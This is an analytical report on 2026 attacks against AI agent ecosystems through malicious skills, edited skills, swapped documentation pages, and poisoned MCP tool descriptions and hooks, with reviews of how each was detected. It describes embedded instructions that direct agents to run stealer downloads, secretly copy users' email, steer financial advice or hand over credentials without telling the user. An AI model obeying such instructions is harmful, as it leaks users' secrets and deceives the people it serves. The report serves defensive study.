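ClawHub was growing too fast for anyone to read every skill. Snyk found that daily submissions rose from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 by early February. Users had no way to report skills until OpenClaw's creator added one after the attacks became public, according to Secure Blink's *Open Claw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills*. Under its later rules, ClawHub automatically hid any skill that more than three users had reported.

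### From a wallet tracker to a password stealer

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, used his own OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) presents the results in the agent's voice. Koi judged 341 skills malicious and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Secure Blink dates the first uploads to 27 January, less than a week before the audit.

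The attackers chose subjects that would attract people with something worth stealing. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 34 tools for Polymarket, a prediction market, and 57 YouTube utilities. Another 29 had names resembling that of ClawHub's own command-line program. Many names consisted of an ordinary phrase followed by five random characters, which suggests a program generated them. Snyk traced more than 40 skills with an identical pattern to one account.

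Suppose a cryptocurrency investor installs a skill called solana-wallet-tracker. Its description is plausible and its documentation looks professional, but the "Prerequisites" section says the skill needs a helper program. On Windows, the instructions lead to a ZIP archive on GitHub and give the password, which keeps antivirus scanners from looking inside. On a Mac, they lead to a text-sharing site with a command to paste into Terminal, the Mac's command-line program.

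The Mac command displays the address of what looks like an official installer. It also decodes a line of Base64 and fetches a script from the attackers' server, which downloads and starts the final program. Koi identified this program as Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, documents and data from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program was a trojan that could record keystrokes.

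The Mac program's code signature had a random name and no Apple developer certificate, so it didn't identify who had signed it. The attackers kept the program outside the skill's folder, so a static scanner that examined only that folder would not have seen it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that the attackers could also switch to a different payload by editing the page on the text-sharing site, without publishing a new version of the skill.

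Deleting the skill did not always end the infection. Some skills that posed as automatic updaters also scheduled a recurring job on the victim's computer that kept contacting the attackers' server.

### Instructions for people, instructions for agents, and code

The Mac setup step reads like directions for a person, who has to visit a page and paste a command. *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by another security company, Antiy, compares it to ClickFix, a trick in which an attacker invents a problem and persuades someone to run the supposed fix. ClickFix works on ordinary websites, and the victim does not need an AI agent.

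However, an agent also reads SKILL.md. An agent with permission to run commands might run the setup step itself, or it might tell the user that the skill needs the helper program, and some users would trust the agent more than a web page. Koi mostly describes users following the instructions, whereas Unit 42 describes the same kind of setup text as directing the agent. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the attack could succeed through either the user or the agent. It is unknown how often an agent, rather than a person, ran the commands.

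Snyk reports that 91% of the malicious skills it confirmed used prompt injection, and argues that this primes the agent to run code it would otherwise reject. We can't infer from this figure how many attackers were trying to manipulate a model, because Snyk's scanner applies the term broadly. In a sample scan that Snyk published, the scanner labelled a setup step like ClawHavoc's as prompt injection because the encoded command was deceptive and unrelated to the skill's stated purpose, but the same text could have been meant for a person.

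Other skills contained text that makes sense only as instructions to an agent. Liu and colleagues found an email skill that told the agent to send the attacker a hidden copy of messages without telling the user. Unit 42 describes a skill called money-radar, which posed as an adviser on financial products. It required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and always to recommend them through links that could earn the publisher a commission. Another skill, letssendit, told agents to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token at the lowest price before distributing any to the agents, and sell it to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

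Neither of the two financial skills needed an infostealer or a stolen password. An antivirus engine that looks for malicious programs would find little in them, so a reviewer would have to decide whether the instructions served the user or the publisher.

Attackers also put malicious code in the skills' own scripts. Koi found two Polymarket skills that could search the market as promised but had a backdoor about 180 lines into the working code. An ordinary search triggered it and gave the attacker control of the computer. A third skill, rankaj, posed as a weather tool and sent OpenClaw's settings file, which can hold keys for other services, to an outside address. In these cases, the malicious code ran when the agent used the skill normally, and the user didn't need to install anything else.

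Koi lists these three skills among six that it separates from ClawHavoc. The other three used a fake login program with similar setup instructions, and their Mac command contacted the same server as the main campaign. The same attackers may well have made those three, so 335 may not be the campaign's exact size.

### Risky, suspicious and malicious skills

Published estimates of how many skills are dangerous vary widely, mainly because researchers examined different registries and counted different things. The table gives the main figures, including some percentages calculated from the published counts.

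| Source and period | Skills examined | Label | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | Malicious | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Snyk, 5 February 2026 | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh | Any security flaw | 1,467 | 36.8% |
| Snyk, 5 February 2026 | The same 3,984 | At least one critical issue | 534 | 13.4% |
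| Snyk, 5 February 2026 | The same 3,984 | Confirmed malicious | 76 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 on skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | The same 98,380 | Confirmed malicious | 157 | 0.16% |

Between Koi's two counts, about two weeks apart, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share of the registry fell because ClawHub nearly quadrupled in size. The new malicious skills included fake security scanners. If the 824 malicious skills include some that ClawHub had already deleted, those still available to users made up less than 7.7% of the registry.

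Snyk's 534 counts skills with critical issues, which are not necessarily malicious. A critical issue might be a download from an unknown source, which could turn out to be harmless. The broader figure of 1,467 includes skills whose authors had accidentally left their own access keys in the files. In its headline, Snyk calls these 1,467 "malicious payloads", which contradicts its article. Human reviewers confirmed 76 skills as malicious, but they checked only hundreds of the 3,984, so the true total was probably higher.

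Snyk reports that its critical-level checks raised no false alarms on the 100 top skills from skills.sh. Those skills are probably more polished than the average one on ClawHub, so the result is only weak evidence of how many of the 534 were false alarms.

The security company ESET examined far more skills, nearly 900,000 from several repositories between March and May 2026. ESET's *Threat Report H1 2026* (2026) counts over 25,000 as suspicious and over 3,000 as malicious, or about 2.8% and 0.3%. The malicious share had been about 1% in March, when ESET had scanned only 60,000 skills. The later scans may have covered different kinds of skills, so the decline does not necessarily mean that skills became safer.

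ESET also uses "malicious" fairly loosely. The label covers some skills for simulated attacks, which security teams use legitimately on their own networks, and a video tool that loaded the user's key for Google's Gemini service. The tool's stated purpose appeared legitimate, but ESET blocked it because its developers could later change the instructions to steal the key. Other researchers might have called it risky rather than malicious.

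At the other extreme, Unit 42 cites an estimate by the security company Bitdefender that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the first few weeks had malicious payloads. A single campaign can quickly raise such a figure in a young registry, because each near-identical skill counts separately. Scanners also give different results for the same ClawHub skills.

None of these percentages measures a user's chance of installing a malicious skill. Snyk says a skill installed in the past month has a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw, but this would be true only if people chose skills at random. Someone who installs a few well-known skills faces a lower risk than someone who tries many new trading bots.

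### How 98,380 skills became 157

Liu and colleagues did more than the other researchers to establish how suspicious skills behaved. They collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which mainly list skills found in public GitHub repositories. Neither registry vetted what it listed. The study did not cover ClawHub, so its results can't confirm or contradict Koi's count.

The first filter looked for 14 patterns, most of them from documented attacks or published lists of risks to agents. The researchers searched the skills' scripts for text such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. They searched SKILL.md the same way, and also used the language model GPT-5.2 to look for hidden instructions, attempts to override the user's instructions, and wording that pushed the agent towards unsafe actions. The filter flagged 4,287 skills.

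The researchers then ran all 4,287 skills in isolated containers with fake credentials. They tried each skill as its documentation described and with requests that GPT-5.2 invented, and repeated the runs three to five times with different inputs. In 762 cases the skill did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address or sending out the fake credentials.

Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 skills by hand, reading the code and comparing each skill's behavior with its documentation. A skill counted as malicious only if both considered it at least probably malicious, and 157 met that standard. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools with a good reason to handle sensitive data, such as password managers. An automatic filter based only on the sandbox alerts would have been wrong about four times in five.

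The registries removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them. The researchers treat the removals as independent confirmation, but they are fairly weak evidence, since a registry has good reason to remove a skill that security researchers call malicious even if it has some doubts.

### Data Thieves, Agent Hijackers and one busy publisher

Liu and colleagues divide most of the malicious skills into two types. The 110 skills they call Data Thieves downloaded and ran outside code, often to collect credentials, but did not try to override the agent's instructions. The 16 Agent Hijackers tried to override the instructions but did not run outside code. One of them forbade the agent to use its tool for asking the user questions. Another eight skills both ran outside code and tried to override the instructions, and 23 did neither.

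One actor was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills, or 54.1%. These skills impersonated 85 brands in 15 industries, including finance and healthcare, and shared 26 identical lines of text. The attacker used this text to assure users that their credentials were safe while the skill installed software from the attacker's server. Once someone has seen a few examples, the campaign is easy to detect because a registry can search new skills for the same lines.

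The researchers report that running outside code and overriding instructions appear together much less often than chance would predict, and conclude that attackers follow two distinct strategies. The distinction is useful, but it is probably weaker than the statistics suggest. At least 83 of the 85 skills from the one actor ran outside code. All 85 came from a single template, so they reflect one attacker's choice rather than 85 separate choices.

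The 157 skills contained 632 labelled weaknesses (the study's term for individual harmful features). Of these, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in executable scripts.

Most of the weaknesses found in SKILL.md were not attempts to manipulate a model. The file contained 532 of the study's 632 weaknesses (84.2%), but only 209 of the 632 were instruction-level attacks, so at least 323 of those in SKILL.md were of other kinds. SKILL.md can contain ordinary commands as well as prose, and the most common weakness in the study was downloading and running a remote script. Scanners for conventional malware can already recognise many of those commands, provided they look inside the .md file.

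In one case, an attacker copied a legitimate skill for making presentations and added three lines to its instructions in SKILL.md so that the agent would run a "backup" script. The script uploaded the user's files to the attacker. Someone who read only one of the two files might have missed the attack, because a backup seemed sensible and the script could have passed for a feature that the user had requested.

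### What the first filter could have missed

The filter cleared 94,093 skills, and almost none of them reached the sandbox. The study would have missed a malicious skill among them if the attack was new, its code was disguised in a way the search patterns didn't cover, or GPT-5.2 misclassified its instructions. The search covered scripts only in Python, JavaScript and Unix shell.

Some skills like those in ClawHavoc could also have gone undetected. GPT-5.2 looked for overridden, hidden or manipulative instructions, but a polite request to install a helper program is none of these. Searching a skill's files also won't find a dangerous command that is on another website.

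Liu and colleagues examined a random sample of the unflagged skills, but only to obtain 150 harmless ones for testing their method. They replaced 12 skills because the two reviewers disagreed about them, although those 12 most needed a closer look. Even if all 12 were harmless, finding no malware in a sample of this size would still be compatible with a malware rate of up to about 2%, or nearly 1,900 skills. The real number may be far lower.

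The researchers estimated how much malware the sandbox missed. They reviewed 413 of the 4,130 skills that were flagged by the filter but not confirmed as malicious. They classified 93.2% of this sample as dormant malware, which runs only under conditions that were absent from the 60-second tests, such as a particular date or the presence of a company's own server. At that rate, about 3,850 of the 4,130 skills would be malicious, almost 25 times the number confirmed.

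That estimate seems too high to accept without better evidence. Nobody saw these skills do any harm, and when the same researchers examined 605 unconfirmed skills that had raised alerts, they found mostly harmless tools. It is safer to treat 157 as a minimum, as Liu and colleagues do, and not to assume that nearly everything else the filter flagged was malware.

### What was new about ClawHavoc

Once someone had run the setup command, ClawHavoc was a conventional malware download. Any criminal could rent the stealer, and it took much the same passwords and wallets as it would have if the victim had visited a fake website. Attackers had already used look-alike names and mass publishing on npm and PyPI. Antivirus software on the victim's computer could examine the stealer without being designed for agents.

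The new part was an earlier step, how the attackers got the command run. npm never executes a download command in a package's README, but an agent may carry out the same command if it appears in SKILL.md. Snyk compares these setup instructions to install scripts. npm runs install scripts itself and can therefore block them, whereas in ClawHavoc the harmful step came after installation, when a person or an agent followed the written instructions.

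ClawHavoc was therefore an agentic supply-chain attack because it spread through agent skills, although it did not always need an agent to act. It relied on the agent less than money-radar or the email skill, which had no effect unless a model obeyed their instructions. Preventing the agent from running commands would have stopped only some of the infections, because the user could still paste the command into Terminal.

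Attackers also kept using the method after the original skills were removed. After the first disclosures, ClawHub added VirusTotal checks and its own scanner, ClawScan. In May 2026 Unit 42 found two more skills on the registry with the same kind of setup instructions, this time for users of the TradingView charting service. The attackers had changed the server and the stealer but kept the "Prerequisites" section.

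## Skills that changed after they passed review, 2026

The ClawHavoc attackers put their setup instructions in SKILL.md, where a careful reviewer could read them. In spring 2026 the security company AIR tested whether a harmless skill could pass review and turn harmful afterwards. AIR changed a web page that the skill pointed to and left the skill itself alone. That summer, attackers on the registry skills.sh edited the skills themselves after the skills had begun to gain users.

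### AIR's landing-page skill

AIR's skill, brand-landingpage, instructed an agent to interview users about their product and then design a web page for it with Stitch, a genuine Google tool. To install Stitch's developer kit, the agent was to follow documentation at an address that had "stitch" in its name but belonged to AIR.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR also collected signs that people take as evidence of quality. AIR proposed adding the skill to a GitHub repository that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The maintainers accepted after a few days, so the skill could display the whole repository's stars. AIR then ran an Instagram ad aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

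At first the address led to the real Stitch documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR. A criminal could have used the same method to read files or reach a company's internal systems, within the agent's permissions.

### What the reviewers approved

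The skill passed every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and the ones skills.sh uses. One of the audits on skills.sh, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), rated the skill safe on 2 May, the day it first appeared there. The audit noted that the agent would install the Stitch kit, and warned of prompt injection, but only through the user's interview answers, not through the documentation page the agent was supposed to follow.

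skills.sh also lists a second copy of the skill, from a little-known repository. When Gen Agent Trust Hub audited that copy on 23 April, it took AIR's domain for the vendor's own and called the installation a standard procedure.

Another registry, Tessl, lists *brand-landingpage* with a passed Snyk security scan and a quality score of 94%. Tessl gave the skill full marks for practical guidance and accepted its reliance on the online documentation, the feature that AIR exploited, as a good reason for leaving out technical details.

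*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) compares AIR's account with the traces that the experiment left on GitHub. Hoppe, an independent writer, found the skill still in the public repository on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report. It contained no download command or hidden script. Its opening steps told the agent to treat the documentation as authoritative, install whatever was missing and spare the user the technical details. The documentation's address appeared much later, in an ordinary list of links. Hoppe points out that an honest author might write the same steps for a new tool that changes often.

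He also argues that the usual scanners could not have caught the attack. They could not have caught the replacement page, because AIR had not yet put it up when they ran. But the file contained the wrong domain from the beginning, so a scanner that compared it with Google's real address for Stitch could have flagged it on the first day.

Some scanners warn about links. Snyk's *stitch-setup* (2026), an audit of an unrelated skill, gives a medium-risk warning because the skill takes code and instructions from an unofficial source while it runs. Users who see such a warning know that somebody else can change what their agent will read, but not whether that person will. Plenty of harmless skills would probably trigger it too.

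### AIR's figure of 26,000 agents

AIR says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The company based this figure on the email addresses its script sent back, and nobody has confirmed it independently. Hoppe could check the file and its link, but neither shows what the linked page contained in June or how many agents followed the link. AIR also had a commercial interest in a large number. The Hacker News notes that the company was launching a managed marketplace for skills and promoted it at the end of its report.

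The registry's counter, on skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), shows 27,500 installs, which is close to AIR's total. The match doesn't necessarily confirm that total, because the counter includes repeated installations and copies that no agent ever used, while AIR claims to have counted agents that ran the script. If both numbers described the same users, almost every installation would have led to an agent running the script, which seems like a high rate. AIR's total may include people who got the skill somewhere else.

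The copy in the little-known repository had 2 stars and 64 installs, according to skills.sh. Most of the skill's reach therefore seems to have come from the popular repository and the advertising, though the numbers don't show which mattered more.

### The Paperclip skills on skills.sh

Vercel, a cloud company, runs skills.sh, a directory of skills stored on GitHub. The install command on its front page, *The Agent Skills Directory*, specifies a GitHub account and repository but no version, so whoever owns the repository can change what the next user installs.

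In July 2026 an attacker exploited this to steal credentials from users of two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign. On 2 July the attacker created a GitHub organisation with a name resembling Paperclip's and copied the project's source code into it, including its skills. By 5 July the copied skills, still identical to the genuine ones, were gaining installs on skills.sh, and one already showed 2,264.

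The next day the attacker added malicious code to the copied Paperclip server in the same repository but did not touch the skills. The skills became dangerous on 11 July, when the attacker added a malicious setup document in seven places. That day they ranked eighth on the registry's list of trending skills.

The setup document told agents to download a program from the attacker's server, run it, and then install Paperclip from the attacker's copy. It presented this copy as the only supported source and warned agents against using the genuine npm package. The downloaded program checked more than 100 places where developers keep credentials and sent whatever it found to the attacker. Its targets included server login keys, cloud accounts, npm and PyPI tokens, and the settings of AI coding tools.

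The download command was only in the setup document, which agents would open only to install or start Paperclip, so reading each skill's main file would have revealed little. Some skills led to that document indirectly. The planning skill, for example, referred the agent to the main Paperclip skill, which referred it to the setup document. A scanner that checked only the planning skill could have found nothing wrong with it.

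The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI. Security researchers detected one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The malicious skills stayed up for 22 days. Zenity noticed them late on 1 August while looking for material for a conference talk. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the people who check skills, because the PyPI packages contained the credential stealer itself, while the skills contained only a command to fetch it. Still, a scanner that read the setup document after 11 July would have had a reasonable chance of finding that command. Zenity's timeline does not mention the registry's audits, so it is unclear whether any scanner did.

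Removing the skills from the registry did not delete installed copies, which users had to remove by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Zenity warns that other repositories and directories may also still hold copies. An empty package will pass any scan, and TechRadar reports that Zenity found hundreds of reserved but empty package names, apparently kept for future attacks.

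### Why 1.7 million installs are not 1.7 million victims

By early August, the install counters for the Paperclip skills totaled more than 1.7 million. Zenity Labs stresses that this is not the number of users, and does not know how many victims there were.

One person can account for many installs. Suppose a developer installs six Paperclip skills on her laptop, and her company's test system installs the same six on a fresh machine every night for 30 nights. If the registry counts every installation, the total rises by 186.

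The published figures suggest that people installed the skills in sets. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installs and six skills together had 46,600, an average of almost 7,800 each, so all six must have had nearly equal counts. By August individual skills had close to 300,000 installs, about a sixth of the 1.7 million total. If most users installed all six at once, that total would represent roughly 300,000 installations of the set, by an unknown and probably much smaller number of people.

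Not every installation led to a theft. Anyone who installed the skills before 11 July and did not update them had clean copies. After that date, the agent still had to open the setup document and follow it, which it might never do for a user who already had Paperclip running. But the counters would have missed anyone who copied the skills from another site. Zenity advises people to treat a computer as compromised if the attacker's program ran on it, and otherwise to investigate.

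### New versions, edited skills and changed links

Any edit to a file changes its hash, or checksum, but whether that helps depends on where the attacker makes the change.

| What changes | Does the file hash change? | Does the change trigger a new scan? | Does pinning protect the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher releases a new version of a package | Yes | Often, because security companies watch for new releases | Yes, until the user updates |
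| The publisher edits a skill | Yes, if the hash covers the whole folder | On ClawHub, yes; for a skill stored on GitHub, only if the registry checks it again | Yes, if the user pins an exact copy |
| The text behind a skill's link changes | No | No | No |

Packages are the easiest of these to protect. npm and PyPI do not let a publisher replace a published file, so an attacker has to release a new one, and projects that pin their dependencies don't receive it.

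Pinning can work just as well for a skill, provided the user pins a specific commit of the repository rather than its latest contents. Someone who had pinned the Paperclip skills on 5 July would have kept the clean ones. The hash has to cover every file in the folder, because an attacker can add a harmful document without changing SKILL.md. Pinning also preserves bad versions, so a user who pinned the skills on 12 July would have kept the malicious instructions.

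Pinning would not have stopped the attack through AIR's skill, because the page the skill linked to could still change. Pinning is still good advice, and The Hacker News recommends it in its article on the attack. Scanning the same files again would not have helped unless the scanner also followed the link. According to the article, Anthropic had already warned in its documentation about skills that fetch outside content, because that content can change after someone has vetted the skill.

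The Paperclip campaign combined an edited skill with a program downloaded from an outside source, which the attacker could replace at any time, as the attackers behind ClawHavoc could with theirs.

Other add-ons have had this problem before. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which found that developers could change the server behind a skill after Amazon had approved the skill. Researchers who study attacks on MCP servers call a harmful change to a tool after its release a "rug pull".

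The most direct remedy is to put the documentation inside the skill's folder, where scanners can read it and a hash of the folder covers it. Somebody then has to update the copy whenever the tool changes, and AIR's excuse for using a link was that Stitch was new and still changing. An agent program could instead ask the user before it fetches instructions from an unfamiliar domain. But a professional auditor accepted the domain with "stitch" in its name, so many users probably would too. Restricting what the agent can reach is less convenient but doesn't depend on anyone spotting the wrong address.

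Hoppe recommends that users write their own skills. This avoids strangers' links, but it would not suit the marketers and designers AIR advertised to, who presumably wanted a skill because they could not easily write one.

### What a signature on a skill would prove

A signature covering a skill's whole folder would show where the skill came from and that none of its files had changed since signing, but how far it can be trusted depends on who signs.

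If publishers sign their own skills, AIR could have signed brand-landingpage, and the signature would have stayed valid after AIR replaced the linked page. SolarWinds' signature on the backdoored Orion library was also valid. The Paperclip attacker could have signed the copied skills too. Signing would have exposed the copies only if the user's software required the real Paperclip project's signature.

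A registry could instead sign each skill after scanning it, to show that those exact files had passed. When the Paperclip attacker added the setup document on 11 July, the old signature would no longer have matched, and an agent program that accepted only signed skills would have refused the new version until the registry scanned it again. Signing would have hindered this attacker if the second scan had found the download command. It would have made no difference to AIR, which never changed the files after the scan.

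ClawHub plans to end its review process by signing each skill, after scanning it, evaluating the results and producing a skill card that documents its origin and risks. As of 31 May 2026, the date of Koc and colleagues' data, it had proposed signing but not implemented it. Koc and colleagues also report that NVIDIA describes its own verified skills as scanned, reviewed and signed. The skills.sh listing for brand-landingpage shows the number of installs, the repository, its stars and the date the skill first appeared, but no signature. In mid-2026, then, users who installed a skill from ClawHub or skills.sh could not count on finding a signature to check.

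## SANDWORM_MODE, 2026: malware that alters agents' configuration files

In February 2026 an attacker added tools to coding agents without the developers' consent, whereas the people who installed AIR's skill or the Paperclip copies had chosen to give their agents something new. The attacker published ordinary-looking npm packages containing malware that registered a fake MCP server with any coding agents it found on the computer. The security company Socket disclosed the campaign on 20 February, according to Hive Pro. It is known as SANDWORM_MODE, after a setting in the malware's code.

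### The packages

The Hacker News lists 19 malicious packages from two npm accounts, plus four that contained nothing harmful yet. More than half of the 19 had look-alike names, such as claud-code for Claude Code and yarsg for yargs, a popular library for command-line programs.

The malware ran when a program imported the package, not through an install script, so npm's later restriction on install scripts would not have stopped it. SafeDep's *npm SANDWORM_MODE Attack* found that one package, yarsg, was harmless because the attacker had apparently forgotten to include the payload file it tried to load.

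The malware's first stage collected npm and GitHub tokens, other secrets stored in environment variables, and cryptocurrency keys, and immediately sent them to the attacker. On a developer's computer, the second stage stayed encrypted for at least 48 hours, and for up to 96 on some machines. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) notes that the malware skipped this wait on automated build systems, which may exist for only a few minutes. Dynamic analysis that ran the package for a minute or two on an ordinary machine could have caught the first thefts but would have missed the second stage.

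The second stage used the stolen tokens to infect the victim's own packages and repositories, as other package worms do. It also changed Git's settings so that every repository the victim later created or cloned would contain a hook that put the malicious dependency back. It altered the configuration of coding agents as well.

The packages were fairly easy to recognise. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) reports that the security company Endor Labs flagged them within two to five minutes of publication. The warning signs were a large block of scrambled code, instructions to decrypt and run it on import, and one account publishing a series of packages with look-alike names. The company is describing its own product, but the signs are plain enough to make its account credible. Finding them requires no knowledge of AI agents.

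### A harmless MCP server entry

Suppose a developer wants her coding agent to use the date function from the first section as an MCP tool. She saves a small server on her computer and adds this entry to the agent's configuration file:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "date-formatter": {
      "command": "node",
      "args": ["/home/dev/tools/date-server.js"]
    }
  }
}
```

The entry contains a name for the server and the command that starts it. When she next opens the agent, the agent program runs that command with her permissions and requests a list of the server's tools. The server's response describes one tool, which turns a date into readable text. The agent program usually adds this description to the context window, where the model reads it.

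Her project may also have a file of standing instructions, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md for many other agents. The model reads this file at the start of the session, so if the file contains an instruction to use British dates, the model will probably choose that style when it calls the tool.

In her setup, the agent program now carries out the server entry mechanically, while the model interprets the standing instructions and the tool description.

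| Artefact | Who reads it | When it takes effect | What a conventional scanner could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry that starts a program: a hook or an MCP server entry | The agent program | A hook at its set event; a server entry when the agent program connects to the server | The command and the program it starts, if the scanner opens agents' settings files |
| Standing instructions: CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or a rules file | The model | Usually from the start of a session | Suspicious commands or invisible characters, but not the meaning of the prose |
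| Tool description | The model | After the server has sent its list of tools | The server's code, if it runs locally; for a remote server there may be no file to scan |

A dependency scanner normally checks the packages a project lists, so it would detect none of these. SafeDep makes a dependency scanner itself, but its *Config Files That Run Code* says that no dependency scan yet fully covers the configuration of editors and agents.

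Reading the entry above reveals only where the server is. The server supplies the tool description each time, so whoever controls the server can change the description without editing the configuration file. Hashing that file would not reveal the change.

### The false MCP server

SANDWORM_MODE saved its server in a hidden folder in the user's home directory. SafeDep found that the malware named the server and its folder by randomly combining words from lists of common developer terms, which makes searching for a particular name nearly useless. The malware then added the server to the settings of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Windsurf and Continue, alongside any existing servers. The new entry would have looked much like the one for the date server.

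The server offered three apparently harmless tools. Their descriptions also instructed the model to read the user's login keys for other machines, Amazon cloud credentials, npm tokens and files of project secrets, then pass them to the tool as an ordinary parameter without telling the user. Raj points out that the text described this as a preparation step the tool needed, which gave the model a plausible reason to comply.

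It is unclear whether any agent complied. A model might have refused, or the agent program might have asked the user before opening the files. Raj and SafeDep both worked from the malware's code, and neither describes a victim whose agent followed the instructions.

Even if an agent obeyed, the attacker might not have received anything. Raj found that the server only saved the secrets to a file on the victim's computer, and that neither stage contained code to send this file out. The Hacker News describes the file as a store for later theft. That may well have been the plan, with the last step unfinished or left for another program.

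The attacker also needed the agent less than the elaborate design suggests. Malware running with the user's permissions can open the same files itself, and Raj's list of what the second stage sent out already includes Amazon credentials and login keys. The false server added a way to keep collecting secrets. It would remain in the agent's settings after the user deleted the package, and could receive secrets created after the infection. Agents also open files routinely, so one more would attract little attention.

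### Features that were switched off

SANDWORM_MODE contained a wiper that would overwrite the files in the user's home folder if the malware could neither spread nor send out data. Raj and SafeDep found the wiper switched off in the samples they examined, and Socket also reported that it was off by default, but CrowdStrike describes it as though it were active.

Another inactive feature would have used a language model running on the victim's computer to rewrite the malware, so that no two copies looked the same. The attacker could have switched on either feature in a later version.

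The MCP feature was switched on, but it was part of the second stage, so a developer who imported one of the packages and removed the infection the same day would probably have had tokens stolen without getting the false server. The analyses by Raj, SafeDep and CrowdStrike do not give a number of victims.

### Hooks in Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma

In May 2026, the Mini Shai-Hulud malware, which spread through TanStack's packages, added hooks to Claude Code and VS Code that reran its credential stealer whenever the victim opened either program, The Hacker News reported. According to Tenable, the malware searched the whole home folder for agents' settings files. The hooks were a simpler method than SANDWORM_MODE's false server because they did not depend on persuading a model.

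A related worm called Miasma appeared at the end of May, and in June it began putting configuration files directly into other people's repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* traces one case from 3 June, when someone, apparently using a stolen access token, pushed matching commits within 49 seconds to five repositories belonging to one developer. The commits were labelled as dependency updates. Each changed six files, five of which existed only to start the sixth, a 4.3-megabyte file containing the stealer.

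Each of the five worked with a different tool. Hooks in Claude Code and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, ran at the start of a session. A VS Code task ran when someone opened the folder, and the project's altered test command also started the malware. For Cursor, the attacker wrote a standing instruction that presented running the file as part of setting up the project. Only the Cursor method required a model to decide to run the malware.

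Accounts differ on whether victims saw a warning. Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, a study of a later strain of the worm, says that several of the hooks ran with no prompt. According to SafeDep's more precise account, Claude Code and Gemini CLI ask whether the user trusts a folder the first time a session starts there, and VS Code blocks such tasks until the user trusts the folder. The hooks then run in later sessions without further confirmation.

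This question protects users less than it seems to. A developer who trusted a repository months ago gets the malicious hook with the next update without seeing the question again. Claude Code also skips the question when a script runs it without a user present. Even a careful developer might approve a colleague's repository, since the worm used legitimate contributors' access.

SafeDep searched GitHub and found 123 repositories containing both the Claude Code hook and the Gemini hook. The real number may have been higher, because GitHub's code search covers only the main branch of the repositories it indexes.

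Kurmi's *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* reports that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories on 5 June after a malicious commit to one of them, durabletask. Fogel writes that the worm reached all 73. GitHub may have disabled some of them as a precaution, so this widely reported number does not show how many contained malicious files.

The worm's source code then became public, on 8 June according to Fogel and on 9 June according to Dataminr, so other attackers no longer had to work out where each targeted AI agent keeps its settings. Fogel counts 14 targeted agents and Dataminr counts 15.

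### Why removing the package may not remove the malware

When a developer uninstalls an npm package, npm deletes the package's folder but has no record of what the package's code changed elsewhere on the computer. A hook in Claude Code's settings therefore remains, as does the false server that SANDWORM_MODE saved in the home folder.

Phoenix Security's *Miasma. The Worm That Lives Inside Your AI Tools* explains that Miasma saved a copy of itself in a separate settings folder and pointed the hook there, so the hook still worked after the package was deleted. The worm encrypted each copy differently, so a scanner could not find them all with one file hash. Reinstalling Claude Code did not help, because the old settings file remained and the malware ran again in the next session.

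The hook is part of the project, so if the repository is shared, everyone who clones it gets the hook. In the cycle Fogel describes, the malware steals a developer's GitHub token, adds hooks to every repository the token can change, and infects the computers of colleagues who open those repositories in an agent. The cycle continues even if npm or PyPI has removed the package that started it.

A developer who installed one of these packages therefore has to check the settings of every agent and editor on the machine, as well as the Git hooks. Miasma had a wiper like the TanStack malware's, so Fogel advises disconnecting the machine and removing the worm's background programs before revoking any tokens.

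### The warnings from 2025

Researchers had demonstrated most of these methods the year before. In March 2025 Pillar Security, the company that later published Fogel's analysis, described an attack it called the Rules File Backdoor. The attacker uses invisible characters to hide instructions from human reviewers in a rules file for Cursor or GitHub Copilot. The assistant then adds malicious code to the programs it writes. Both vendors replied that users were responsible for reviewing what the assistants produced.

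In April 2025 Invariant Labs published a demonstration of an attack it called tool poisoning. Its example was a tool for adding two numbers, with a description that included instructions for the agent to read private files and pass their contents in an extra parameter. SANDWORM_MODE's false server used almost the same technique ten months later. Invariant Labs assumed that the user had connected to a malicious server, whereas SANDWORM_MODE made the connection itself.

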